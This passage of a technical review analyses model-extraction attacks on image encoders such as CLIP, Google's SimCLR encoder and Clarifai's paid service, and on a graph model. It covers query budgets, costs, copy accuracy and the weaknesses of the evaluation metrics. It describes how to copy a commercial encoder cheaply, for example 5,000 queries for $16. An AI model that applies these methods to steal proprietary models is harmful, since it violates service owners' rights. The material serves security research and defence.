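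In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the copier trains its own encoder instead of starting from public weights. It trains the encoder on its own unlabelled pictures with a self-supervised method, then adds a classification layer. The copier then sends the target the pictures on which the copy is least certain, trains the copy on the answers, and repeats this until the query budget runs out. The table gives agreement with a CIFAR-10 classifier. The autoencoders learn by reconstructing pictures, and the denoising version also has to remove added noise.

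| Queries | Random pictures, no pre-training | Basic autoencoder | Denoising autoencoder | SimCLR | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.38% | 38.19% | 38.13% | 63.60% | 71.75% |
| 2,000 | 40.96% | 41.27% | 45.02% | 70.19% | 76.40% |
| 4,000 | 46.54% | 51.72% | 49.57% | 79.12% | 80.25% |

Copies that started from MoCo weights reached much higher agreement with 1,000 queries than copies without pre-training reached with 4,000 random queries, so they needed at least three-quarters fewer queries. The two groups also differed in how their pictures were chosen. However, the copies in the autoencoder columns used the same rule for choosing pictures as the MoCo copies and gained only about three points at 1,000 queries, so most of MoCo's advantage probably comes from the pre-training.

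It is less clear how much the target contributed. The copier had all of the target's training pictures, and a classifier's answers for its own training pictures are mostly the correct labels, so labelling 1,000 pictures by hand might have worked as well. This explanation does not apply to a second experiment, in which the target was trained on STL-10's labelled pictures and the copier had only unlabelled ones from other classes. There, MoCo still raised agreement at 1,000 queries from 30.26% to 62.69%.

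The gains from pre-training varied widely across commercial classifiers. For a traffic-sign classifier hosted by Microsoft, agreement after 4,000 queries was 47.21% with MoCo and 41.84% without pre-training. For Clarifai's classifier for images unsuitable for the workplace, agreement after 1,080 queries was 91.50% with SimCLR and 50.25% without pre-training. Clarifai's classifier has only two possible answers, so the copy without pre-training did about as well as guessing.

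Raj and Varma (2024) start their copies from public weights in *Examining the Threat Landscape*. Their targets are classifiers built on public networks, and each returns only its top label. The copier sends 5,000 ImageNet images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier built on ResNet-18, agreement between the copy and the target was 77.12% when the copy used a CLIP image encoder and 64.53% when it used a ResNet-34.

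The ResNet-34 also started from public weights, so the difference of 12.6 points does not measure their benefit. The copies differed in architecture and pre-training data, and Raj and Varma retrained the whole ResNet-34 but only the final layer of the CLIP encoder. A stronger starting network did not always produce a better copy. On Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, ResNet-34 copies of the smaller targets sometimes matched or outperformed copies based on vision transformers.

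In another test, the copier had the same public ResNet-18 weights as the target and needed to learn only the final layer. Its agreement with the target on CIFAR-10 was 69.42%, compared with 73.20% for a copy built on ViT-L/16, a much larger vision transformer. So when the target returned only labels, stronger embeddings helped this copier slightly more than having the target's own weights. If an embedding service sold the output of an unmodified public encoder, though, a copier who identified the encoder could download it.

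### A control for public starting weights

A copy that starts from a good public encoder may score high without having learned much from the target. The necessary control is a second network that starts from the same public weights and trains on the same pictures without querying the target, for example with SimCLR's loss. A third network that starts from random weights and uses all the queries would show how much the public weights help.

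Suppose the target scores 80%, the copy with public weights 78%, the control without queries 76%, and the copy with random weights 72%. Starting from public weights instead of random ones improves the copy by six points, but the queries improve the public encoder by only two. Dividing the accuracy of the copy with public weights by the target's gives 0.975, which doesn't show either difference. To measure how many queries the public weights save, researchers would also need to run both copies at several query budgets and compare how many queries each needs to reach the same score.

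The baseline without queries in the StolenEncoder paper is only part of this control, because it does not start from public weights. Raj and Varma do not report results for copies made without queries, and they need this control even though they measure agreement with the target. A perfect classifier that had never queried the target would agree with it on every picture the target got right, so its agreement would equal the target's accuracy. When Raj and Varma used ViT-L/16 to copy 21 targets whose owners had trained only the final layer, each copy's agreement was below its target's accuracy.

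Differences in the targets' own accuracy complicate the paper's main finding that classifiers built on stronger public models are easier to copy. On CIFAR-10, agreement was 94.28% for a ViT-L/16 target and 73.20% for a ResNet-18 target, but the ViT-L/16 target was also more accurate (97.61% versus 80.74%). Two accurate classifiers will often agree even if neither has learned anything from the other.

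Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. On Indoor-67, which has 67 kinds of indoor scene, a ResNet-50 copy that started from the same public weights as its target labelled 22.09% of test pictures correctly but agreed with the target on 42.69%, so both gave the same wrong label on at least 20.6%. Some of these shared mistakes could come from the starting weights, and measuring how many would require a version trained without queries to the target.

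## Tests on released and commercial encoders

Most of the targets described so far were small encoders that the researchers trained themselves. The same four groups also copied larger encoders trained and released by other organisations, and one that a company sells.

| Researchers | Target | Copier's pictures | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziedzic and colleagues | ResNet-50 released with SimSiam, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet or CIFAR-10 | 50,000 to 250,000 |
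| Liu and colleagues | Google's SimCLR encoder, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 64,058 from STL-10 | 64,058 |
| Liu and colleagues | CLIP's image encoder, a modified ResNet-50 | 113,000 from STL-10 | 113,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Clarifai's General Embedding encoder, design undisclosed | 5,000 from STL-10 | 5,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | Google's SimCLR encoder | 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 400,000 |
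| Wu and colleagues | CLIP's image encoder | 60,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 600,000 |
| Sha and colleagues | A vision transformer, MAE and CLIP | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN or Fashion-MNIST | a new view of each picture in every epoch |

Anyone can download these encoders except Clarifai's, so copying the downloadable ones has no practical use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Google's encoder and CLIP as stand-ins for future encoders that a company might keep private.

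### Contrastive and regression copies of an ImageNet encoder

Of these tests, only the one by Dziedzic and colleagues compares losses at several query budgets. They sent unaugmented images and scored each copy with a linear probe on five tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of their runs.

| Encoder | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
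| Target | – | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| InfoNCE copy | 250,000 from ImageNet | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |
| InfoNCE copy | 200,000 from ImageNet | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| MSE copy | 200,000 from ImageNet | 56.1 | 22.6 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 87.6 |
| InfoNCE copy | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | 32.9 | 56.8 | 51.5 | 82.1 |
| MSE copy | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 43.9 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 61.7 |

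With 250,000 queries, the accuracy ratio was 0.98 on Fashion-MNIST, about 0.90 on STL-10 and SVHN, 0.89 on CIFAR-10, and 0.80 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes rather than the ten in each of the other datasets. The paper's conclusion gives an accuracy gap of at most 1% on Fashion-MNIST and up to 17% on CIFAR-100. Neither figure matches the paper's table, where the smallest gap on Fashion-MNIST is 1.4 points and the gap on CIFAR-100 at the largest query budget is 14.5 points.

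At 200,000 queries, the MSE copy trailed the InfoNCE copy by 23 points on CIFAR-10, 31 on CIFAR-100 and 33 on STL-10. Extra queries barely helped the MSE copy, which had already reached 51.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50,000. Small gradients are unlikely to be the cause of the gap, though they may have held back some of the regression losses in the experiments on small encoders. These runs used the LARS optimiser, which scales each layer's step to the size of that layer's weights, so a uniformly small gradient does not produce small steps.

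The MSE copy beat the InfoNCE copy on SVHN, 55.4% to 48.3%, but the InfoNCE results for that task are erratic. As the number of queries grew from 50,000 to 250,000, InfoNCE's accuracy went from 62.1% to 61.5%, then 48.3%, then 71.5%. The last jump, 23 points from 25% more queries, is probably due more to variation between runs than to the extra pictures.

The MSE copy made with CIFAR-10 pictures scored 75.7% on CIFAR-10, well above the MSE copy made with four times as many ImageNet pictures. But the CIFAR-10 copy scored only 27.3% on STL-10, even though the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. STL-10's photographs are larger and sharper, so the copy may have learned the target's embeddings for tiny pictures without learning much that carries over to other kinds of pictures. The InfoNCE copy made with the same CIFAR-10 pictures scored 56.8% on STL-10.

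Whether the target had been trained on the copier's pictures mattered much less. With 50,000 queries and InfoNCE, ImageNet test pictures gave 64.0% on CIFAR-10 and training pictures 65.2%. Test pictures did slightly better on three of the five tasks, and the largest difference on any task was 4.5 points, on STL-10.

### Google's encoder, CLIP and Clarifai

Liu and colleagues used the same StolenEncoder settings for these encoders as for their small ones, including a ResNet-34 as the copy and a downstream classifier with two hidden layers. The table gives downstream accuracy in percent, with the accuracy ratio in brackets after the copy's score.

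| Task | Google's encoder | Copy | CLIP | Copy | Clarifai | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.18 | 98.70 (1.01) | 98.66 | 96.56 (0.98) | 97.39 | 97.04 (1.00) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.49 | 89.91 (0.98) | 90.37 | 84.75 (0.94) | 89.57 | 88.15 (0.98) |
| SVHN | 72.73 | 78.56 (1.08) | 70.87 | 71.27 (1.01) | 67.21 | 68.42 (1.02) |
| GTSRB | 75.29 | 76.96 (1.02) | 80.46 | 74.50 (0.93) | 61.00 | 58.16 (0.95) |

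These copies came much closer to their targets than the MSE copy of the SimSiam encoder did, although StolenEncoder also uses regression. Part of the difference comes from StolenEncoder's test tasks, which do not include CIFAR-100 or any other set of varied photographs. But on the two tasks that both papers used, StolenEncoder did better with fewer queries. Its copy of Google's encoder had ratios of 0.98 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.08 on SVHN after 64,058 queries, while the MSE copy had 0.95 and 0.70 after 200,000. The poor MSE results therefore do not show that regression fails on large encoders. StolenEncoder adds augmented pictures and uses plain Euclidean distance, and the tests do not separate the effects of these two differences.

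Liu and colleagues chose STL-10 for the copier because Google's encoder had already been trained on ImageNet. But STL-10's pictures also come from ImageNet, so the encoder had probably been trained on many of them at a higher resolution. The RDA tests with Tiny ImageNet have the same overlap. The results for ImageNet test and training pictures suggest that the overlap helps the copier only a little, but neither group tested Google's encoder with pictures from a separate source.

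CLIP was the hardest of the three encoders to copy, although it received the most queries. Its copy lost 5.6 points on Fashion-MNIST and 6.0 on traffic signs. CLIP trained only with crops, so it may be less invariant than a SimCLR encoder to the copier's augmentations. Another possible cause is that CLIP learned from a far wider range of pictures than STL-10 contains. The results also fit the interpretation of Liu and colleagues, who see them as evidence that the attack works even when the copier's augmentations do not overlap with the target's.

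Clarifai's encoder is the only target here that Liu and colleagues had to query through a paid interface. The company does not disclose the encoder's architecture, training method, training data or input size. A copy trained with 5,000 queries still came within three points of the target on every task and slightly beat it on SVHN. The researchers notified Clarifai that its service was vulnerable.

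The Clarifai test has no control without queries, so it does not show how much the 5,000 embeddings contributed. The scores on traffic signs suggest that a control could have done well. Clarifai's own encoder reached 61.00% on them, while in an earlier experiment Liu and colleagues got 71.40% by training SimCLR on 2,500 ImageNet images without any queries. The two experiments may have used different image sizes, so the comparison is rough, but a copier who cared about traffic signs might have done better without the service. A service may also alter its embeddings before returning them, and later work such as *BESA* studies how well copying works in that case.

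Wu and colleagues copied Google's encoder and CLIP into a ResNet-18, a smaller network than either target, and tested the copies with a linear probe. Their eight accuracy ratios for the two encoders run from 0.81 to 0.99, and six of them are 0.94 or higher. These figures are not directly comparable with StolenEncoder's, because Wu and colleagues used a smaller copy and a weaker probe. Their method, RDA, also used fewer pictures but more than five times as many queries. They kept the version of each copy that scored best on CIFAR-10 during training, which requires labelled pictures.

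### What the copies cost

Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the 5,000 queries used to copy its encoder cost $16. Liu and colleagues compare this with the $931.60 they paid to train and test their four downstream classifiers through the service. That amount matches the price of one query for each of the 291,128 training and test pictures in the four datasets. A customer with the copied encoder could compute all those embeddings on their own computer. The saving depends on how many embeddings the customer needs, and someone with fewer than 5,000 pictures would save nothing.

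At the same price, StolenEncoder's queries would cost $205 for Google's encoder and $362 for CLIP. RDA's would cost $1,280 and $1,920, and the 250,000 queries to the SimSiam encoder would cost $800. Sending a new view of each picture in every epoch, as Cont-Steal does, would take 11.3 million queries and cost about $36,000 for 100 epochs on the 113,000 pictures used to copy CLIP.

Training the copies took little compute. StolenEncoder took 30.4 hours on one GPU for Google's encoder and 53.9 hours for CLIP. RDA took 10.8 and 16.2 hours, but on a different GPU and with smaller networks and fewer images.

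Liu and colleagues give CLIP's training time as 432 hours on 592 processors, or 255,744 processor-hours, which is about 4,700 times the copy's. This ratio overstates the saving, because Radford and colleagues reported the 432 hours for the largest ResNet in the CLIP family, while the encoder copied here is one of the smallest. The gap would still be very large, since CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures and the copier used less than 0.03% of that number.

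### Cont-Steal on a vision transformer, MAE and CLIP

Sha and colleagues tested Cont-Steal and their MSE baseline on three encoders available online: ViT, MAE and CLIP. ViT, or vision transformer, is a network architecture that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. It is not a training method, and MAE normally uses the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, classifiers built on the target encoders scored 89.6% for ViT, 90.0% for MAE and 90.3% for CLIP. The table gives each copy's agreement with its target on that task.

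| Copier's pictures | ViT, MSE | ViT, Cont-Steal | MAE, MSE | MAE, Cont-Steal | CLIP, MSE | CLIP, Cont-Steal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.967 | 0.555 | 0.712 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| STL-10 | 0.553 | 0.942 | 0.451 | 0.624 | 0.550 | 0.905 |
| SVHN | 0.587 | 0.944 | 0.419 | 0.548 | 0.578 | 0.893 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.602 | 0.696 | 0.395 | 0.501 | 0.465 | 0.598 |

Cont-Steal beat the baseline in all 12 comparisons, often by more than 0.3. The baseline does not augment the pictures, so the table does not show how much of the lead comes from the contrastive loss.

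The ViT results are strong evidence of copying because they imply shared mistakes. The target mislabels 10.4% of the test pictures. With CIFAR-10 pictures, the copy disagrees with it on only 3.3%, so both must give the same wrong label on at least 7.1%. An accurate classifier trained without querying the target would be unlikely to make so many of the same errors. The CLIP results do not support this argument. With STL-10 pictures, the copy disagrees with the target on 9.5% and the target is wrong on 9.7%, so the two are guaranteed to give the same wrong label on only 0.2%.

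Agreement was surprisingly high when the copier used SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. It reached 0.944 for ViT and 0.893 for CLIP, about the same as with photographs of animals and vehicles. In the tests on a small BYOL encoder, SVHN had lowered agreement from over 0.8 to 0.655. It is hard to see how a network that starts from random weights and is trained only on house numbers could learn to separate cats from dogs almost as well as its target.

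Starting from public weights would explain this, since the copy would already have learned features for animals. Sha and colleagues do not state the starting weights for these runs, and they report no copies trained without queries. Results with Fashion-MNIST were much worse for the same encoders, so good starting weights would not have been enough. Until someone repeats the test with known starting weights, the SVHN results are weak evidence that any set of pictures will work for copying an encoder.

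### Why MAE might be harder to copy

Of the three targets, MAE had the lowest agreement with its copies for all four sets of pictures and both methods. Its copies were also poor encoders. The copy made with STL-10 pictures had an agreement of 0.624 with MAE, which scores 90.0%, so the copy scored between 52.4% and 72.4%, at least 17.6 points below MAE.

These results rule out some simple explanations. MAE was as accurate as the other targets, so the copies did not inherit a weakness from it. If the released MAE encoder is a standard one, it shares its architecture with ViT, so the architecture alone cannot be the obstacle. The pattern also does not depend on one loss or one set of pictures. Sha and colleagues offer no explanation, and they tested a single MAE encoder on a single task.

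One possible reason is that MAE's training does not encourage the invariance Cont-Steal relies on. If the target's embedding changes a lot between views of an image, the copy has a noisy training signal that it cannot predict from its own view. The strong distortions in these runs would make this worse.

This account fits Cont-Steal's smaller advantage on MAE. With STL-10 pictures, Cont-Steal raised agreement over the baseline by 0.173 for MAE, compared with 0.389 for ViT and 0.355 for CLIP. The account does not explain why the baseline also did worst on MAE, because the baseline gives both networks the same unaltered picture. Even with CIFAR-10 pictures, the baseline's agreement was 0.555 for MAE, compared with 0.745 for ViT and 0.815 for CLIP.

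Another possible cause, which would affect both methods, is that MAE's embeddings may vary mostly with colours, textures and layout, and little with the kind of object in the picture, because MAE learns to rebuild missing pixels. If, hypothetically, differences between classes accounted for 5% of the embeddings' variance, a copy could eliminate 95% of the squared error and still miss everything that separates the classes. If they accounted for half of the variance, the same remaining error could remove at most a tenth of the class information. A linear probe on the target would find the classes in either case, because it can give large weights to small differences.

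He and colleagues' results on MAE offer at best indirect support for this. Retraining the whole network on ImageNet labels gave accuracy 11 points higher than a linear probe did. The way the embedding was formed could also matter, because a vision transformer produces a vector for each patch, and Sha and colleagues do not specify how they reduced these to one.

Two experiments would help separate the causes. A copier could send the target the same view that the copy receives, which would remove the mismatch between views. If agreement for MAE then rose to the level of the other encoders, invariance would be the likely cause. Researchers could also measure how much of each target's spread lies between classes, which requires no copying.

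### Whether a copy of CLIP still works with the text encoder

All the tests on CLIP's image encoder trained a new classifier on the copy's embeddings. None used zero-shot classification, which compares image embeddings with fixed embeddings of the class names and so cannot correct for errors such as a rotation of the whole embedding space.

StolenEncoder, Cont-Steal and RDA all train the copy by comparing its embedding with the target's entry by entry, so a copy that rotated the embedding space would have a high loss. In principle, a good enough copy would therefore work with the original text encoder. The copier would also need access to that encoder, which is public in CLIP's case. If a private service sold text embeddings as well, the copier could send it the class names, using one query per class.

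How good the copy must be follows from a short calculation. Let t and c be the target's and the copy's embeddings of a picture, and let z be the text embedding of a class, all scaled to length one. CLIP's score for the class is the dot product of the picture's embedding with z. Replacing the target with the copy changes it by

$$|z\cdot c - z\cdot t| \;\le\; \lVert c - t\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

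where θ is the angle between c and t. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, the limit is 0.316. At 0.99 it is 0.141.

The label depends on the difference between the scores of two classes. If their text embeddings are z₁ and z₂, replacing the target's image embedding t with the copy's embedding c changes that difference by at most ‖z₁ − z₂‖ times ‖c − t‖. In an invented example, the two text embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, which puts them 0.632 apart. If the copy's cosine similarity to the target is 0.95, the difference can change by at most 0.2, so the copy keeps the two classes in the same order whenever the target's lead is larger than that. To guarantee the order when the lead is only 0.02, the copy's cosine similarity to the target would have to be at least 0.9995.

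The guarantee assumes the worst case, where the copy's error points along the line between the two text embeddings. CLIP's ResNet-50 returns 1,024 numbers, and an error in a random direction would have only about 1/32 of its length along any particular line. In the example, the lead would then typically change by about 0.006 instead of 0.2. But a copy's errors are probably not random. Small differences between similar classes are likely to be among the hardest things to copy, and errors in them point in the directions that change the lead. Predicting the copy's zero-shot accuracy would therefore require knowing both CLIP's leads on real pictures and the direction of the copy's errors.

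Papers on image encoders report few measurements of how close a copy's embeddings are to the target's. In a test of a method for detecting copies, Sha and colleagues report a cosine-similarity score of 0.393 for a Cont-Steal copy made with SVHN pictures and 0.00 for an independently trained encoder. If 0.393 is the ordinary cosine between embeddings, the distance between them is 1.10, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The target was a small encoder, so the figure does not apply to copies of CLIP, but it shows that a copy can be clearly related to its target while most of its embeddings point in noticeably different directions.

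Dziedzic and colleagues used 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to copy the SimSiam encoder, then measured the Euclidean distance between each copy's embeddings and the original's. The average was 25.2 for the copy trained with MSE, 36.2 with InfoNCE and 119.6 with the soft nearest neighbour loss, compared with 65.8 for an encoder trained separately in the same way as the original. Euclidean distance depends on the length of the embeddings as well as their direction, whereas zero-shot classification ignores length. The soft nearest neighbour loss can favour embeddings that are too long, which may be why its copy was farther from the original than the separately trained encoder was.

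### Zero-shot copies of a graph model

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) did test zero-shot classification, but on a related kind of model. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, they copied GraphCLIP, which applies CLIP's approach to graphs. A graph here is a network of items with text attached, such as papers linked by citations. GraphCLIP's graph encoder embeds an item together with its neighbours, and its text encoder embeds short descriptions of the classes.

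The copier trained a new graph encoder by regression alone, on embeddings scaled to length one, then combined it with the original text encoder, which is public. The copier had none of the text summaries used to train GraphCLIP to match graphs with text. Xu and colleagues tried three smaller architectures and tested them on seven graphs that the copier had not used as queries. The averages below are recalculated from their per-graph results.

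| Graph encoder | Adjustable values | Average zero-shot accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP (target) | 128.0 million | 62.4% | – |
| Copy, graph transformer (GPS) | 11.1 million | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Copy, graph attention network (GAT) | 2.9 million | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| Copy, graph convolutional network (GCN) | 1.0 million | 61.8% | 80.2% |

Regression was therefore enough to keep the copy compatible with the text encoder. Two copies nearly matched the target's average accuracy at a small fraction of its size. They still labeled many items differently from the target, and the GAT copy did so on about one item in six. The GPS copy agreed with the target most often but was the least accurate, so its changes more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

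Xu and colleagues also prove when the copy and the target must choose the same label. Suppose the two encoders' embeddings of every queried item are less than ε apart, and every new item is less than ε from some queried item under both encoders. The copy's embedding of a new item is then less than ε from its embedding of the queried item, which is less than ε from the target's embedding of the queried item, which is less than ε from the target's embedding of the new item. The two embeddings of the new item are therefore less than 3ε apart. The labels match if the copy's score for its chosen label exceeds its score for each other label by at least 3κε, where κ is the distance between the text embeddings of the two labels being compared.

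The same reasoning applies to the target's scores, so the labels can differ only where the target's own lead is below 3κε. Disagreement may still be common, because many items may have leads that narrow. In Xu and colleagues' results, agreement for these copies ranges from 68% to 94% across the seven graphs, although they write that the distance between the embeddings is close to zero in practice and leads to near-perfect agreement. Either the embeddings are not that close on new graphs, or small errors change many labels.

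In practice, too, a copy can agree less with its target on items that the queries don't cover. The GCN copy made by querying only with data from one social network agreed with the target on 93.3% of items in another, Instagram, but on only 36.5% in Cora, a graph of academic papers. A CLIP copy made with one narrow kind of picture might show a similar drop on other kinds.

CLIP is probably harder to copy than GraphCLIP. GraphCLIP's inputs include text that a language model has already turned into embeddings, so even a small copy starts with information about meaning, while an image encoder has to work from pixels. The seven graphs also have only 6 to 12 classes each, while zero-shot tests on ImageNet use 1,000, so there are more chances for a wrong class with a similar score to overtake the correct one.

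Unlike the graph copier, a copier of CLIP can also train on captions. Xu and colleagues point out that captioned pictures are easy to find online, and that work on vision models often adds a contrastive loss between pictures and captions to the regression. This loss trains the copy directly against the text embeddings, so it can correct errors that change zero-shot labels even where the copy's image embeddings don't match the target's exactly.

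## What downstream scores can and cannot show

Most of the results so far are classification scores. A score near the target's does not prove that a copy is close, because two encoders with quite different embeddings can support equally accurate classifiers. Liu and colleagues justify StolenEncoder's loss by reasoning in the other direction: if two encoders return similar embeddings for any picture, classifiers built on them should have similar accuracy.

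### Copies that beat their targets

In StolenEncoder's main experiment, Liu and colleagues copied three SimCLR encoders using ImageNet images and tested each copy on four tasks. The table gives the accuracy ratios and the accuracies on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images.

| Target trained on | MNIST ratio | Fashion-MNIST ratio | GTSRB ratio | SVHN, target | SVHN, copy | SVHN ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
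| STL-10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 56.97% | 73.50% | 1.29 |
| Food-101 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 62.22% | 77.50% | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 59.63% | 77.04% | 1.29 |

A ratio of 1.29 means that the copy reads house numbers more accurately than the target, which is useful to a copier who wants it for that task. It also shows that the copy differs from the target, because an exact copy would have a ratio of 1. For the STL-10 target, the copy must have been right and the target wrong on at least 16.53% of the test pictures, or about 4,300 of 26,032. A copy that scored 16.53 points below the target would have a ratio of 0.71 and the same minimum number of disagreements.

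Liu and colleagues explain this result by saying that SVHN resembles ImageNet more than it resembles the targets' training sets. That is hard to accept for the STL-10 target, whose training pictures also came from ImageNet. The target had trained on 105,000 of them and the copier had only 5,250 ImageNet pictures, yet the copy outscored the target by a wide margin.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues also counts against this explanation. They used RDA to make three copies of a CIFAR-10 encoder, each with 2,500 pictures from a different dataset. The copy made with house numbers did worst on SVHN, which also consists of house numbers. It scored 68.78%, compared with 73.70% for the copy made with traffic signs and 75.21% for the one made with CIFAR-10 pictures. SVHN queries did help on SVHN in experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues, but those used more queries and a different loss, so the effect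 of similarity remains unclear.

Wu and colleagues suggest instead that a target fits its own training set more closely than the copy does, and so does worse on unfamiliar images. This would explain why their copy of an STL-10 encoder scored 70.67% on SVHN while the target scored 61.85%, but not why their CIFAR-10 target and its copy scored almost the same, at 73.78% and 73.74%. A SimCLR encoder trained on the copier's own images would show how much of the SVHN result depends on the target, but Liu and colleagues report that baseline only for traffic signs.

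### Easy tasks and weak targets

Ratios close to 1 can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues' results for several methods show how much the ratio depends on the task. The last three columns come from a smaller experiment with larger pictures, and the paper does not name the target for that experiment. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird.

| Method | MNIST | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet | Food-101 | CUB-200-2011 |
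|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE baseline | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| StolenEncoder | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Cont-Steal | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| RDA | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The best and worst copies differ by three points on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but by 81 on traffic signs. Someone who tested the MSE copy only on MNIST would have thought it nearly perfect.

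MNIST accuracy is a weak test of a copied encoder because the task hardly needs an encoder. A network about the size of Liu and colleagues' downstream classifier, which has hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, can reach about 98% from the raw pixels. Their three target encoders scored between 97.6% and 97.9%.

Two encoders could also treat fine texture quite differently without any effect on downstream scores, because the test images are small. In StolenEncoder's main experiment, Liu and colleagues resized everything to 32 × 32, or 1,024 pixels, compared with 50,176 in the 224 × 224 images that Google's encoder and CLIP take. Their tests on those two encoders did use 224 × 224 inputs, but the originals in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN are no more than 32 pixels wide, and enlarging an image adds no detail.

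The bird photographs are a harder test, and even RDA's copy kept only 57% of the target's accuracy on them. The copy kept 95% on Tiny ImageNet, but that is less impressive because Wu and colleagues normally take the copier's pictures from that dataset. They report only ratios for these three tasks, so it isn't clear how accurately the target classified the birds.

The ratio of a copy's accuracy to its target's becomes erratic when the target is weak. One of Wu and colleagues' targets, a MobileNetV2, scored 27.54% on SVHN and its copy scored 58.54%, a ratio of 2.13. On traffic signs the same copy had a ratio of 0.71. The average over four tasks was 1.24, which would suggest that the copy improved on the target, even though it was nearly a third less accurate on traffic signs. A VGG19 target scored 13.27% on traffic signs and its copy 11.25%. The ratio of 0.85 seems fairly high, but both classifiers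 misread more than 86% of the signs, and the ratio does not show whether they made the same mistakes.

The main comparisons in the attack papers leave out two reference encoders that would make these numbers easier to interpret. One is a network with random weights, which would show what the downstream classifier can achieve almost by itself. The other is an encoder trained separately on the target's data with the target's method, but from a different random start. It would probably have a ratio close to 1 on most tasks, even though it received no embeddings from the target.

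### What agreement adds

Agreement can distinguish classifiers with the same accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right on 80 of 100 images can give the same label to anywhere from 60 to 100 of them. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over ten classes, they would agree on about 64. Separately trained classifiers usually agree more often than that, because they tend to misclassify the same images.

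Sha and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rise together across their attacks, roughly along the line accuracy = 0.940 × agreement. They conclude that agreement is also a suitable measure of an attack's success. But some of this relationship is unavoidable, because agreement cannot exceed one minus the gap in accuracy between the target and the copy. If the target is accurate and the copy is not, agreement must be low too. A set of copies ranging from failed to good would therefore show a strong correlation even if agreement gave no information beyond accuracy.

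The line also cannot hold for every target. An exact copy has an agreement of 1 and the same accuracy as its target. In Sha and colleagues' watermarking test, a CIFAR-10 encoder scored about 0.50 on SVHN, so an exact copy of it would fall far below the line on that task.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, but two classifiers can agree on most pictures without sharing any mistakes. When Sha and colleagues copied a SimCLR encoder with CIFAR-10 pictures, the Cont-Steal copy had an accuracy of 0.854 and an agreement with the original of 0.845, so all of the agreement could come from pictures that both classifiers labelled correctly. Researchers could count the shared mistakes and compare the number with that for a separately trained encoder. Even an exact copy may not reach perfect agreement, because two classifiers trained on the same embeddings from different random starts can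 disagree on some pictures.

*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues, 2022) is about proving that someone has copied an encoder. It argues more broadly that one downstream task cannot show how similar two encoders are, because the task reduces a long embedding to a single label and depends on the choice of data and training method.

A linear probe picks the class with the highest score, so its label depends only on the differences between class scores. With ten classes, at most nine of these differences are independent, so the label depends on at most nine directions in a 512-dimensional embedding. Of Wu and colleagues' seven main tasks, five have ten classes, one has 43 and one has 100. Together, linear probes for these tasks would depend on at most 45 + 42 + 99 = 186 directions. A copy could lose the other 326 completely, and the seven probes trained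 on the target's embeddings would still give the same labels on the copy's. Copies trained on whole embeddings are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but the seven scores could not reveal it if they did.

### Comparing the embeddings themselves

In an appendix to their paper on extraction attacks, Dziedzic and colleagues measured how far each copy's embeddings were from the target's. The table below gives the average Euclidean distances for a CIFAR-10 encoder queried with CIFAR-10 pictures. The last column repeats the accuracies from their comparison of losses with 9,000 queries.

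| Encoder | Distance, 9,000 queries | Distance, 50,000 queries | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 9,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft nearest neighbour copy | 14.4 | 12.8 | 76.9% |
| MSE copy | 26.6 | 14.6 | 75.5% |
| InfoNCE copy | 44.0 | 40.0 | 75.5% |
| Trained separately, different random start | 34.1 | 34.1 | not reported |

The MSE and InfoNCE copies had the same downstream accuracy, so that score alone would not have revealed that the InfoNCE copy's embeddings were much farther from the target's. They were even farther than those of an encoder that had never received the target's embeddings.

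However, the distances do not show that the InfoNCE copy learned less, because its embeddings may differ from the target's mainly in length. Measuring the distance after scaling every embedding to length one would settle this, but the appendix does not report that measurement. Dziedzic and colleagues conclude only that distance reliably distinguishes MSE copies from a separately trained encoder and is much less reliable for copies trained with the two contrastive losses.

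The dataset-inference paper by Dziedzic and colleagues proposes two other scores. One is based on cosine similarity, and the other on mutual information, the amount that one encoder's embeddings reveal about the other's:

$$I(t,c) = H(t) + H(c) - H(t,c), \qquad S = \frac{I(t,c) - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of how varied a set of embeddings is, and H(t, c) is the entropy of the two encoders' embeddings joined end to end. I_min is the target's mutual information with a network with random weights, and I_max is its mutual information with itself. A score of 0 therefore means no closer to the target than a random network, and 1 means as close as the target is to itself. Shuffling the entries of a copy's embeddings would sharply lower its cosine similarity to the target but not change the information in them, so the second score is better at recognising a disguised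 copy.

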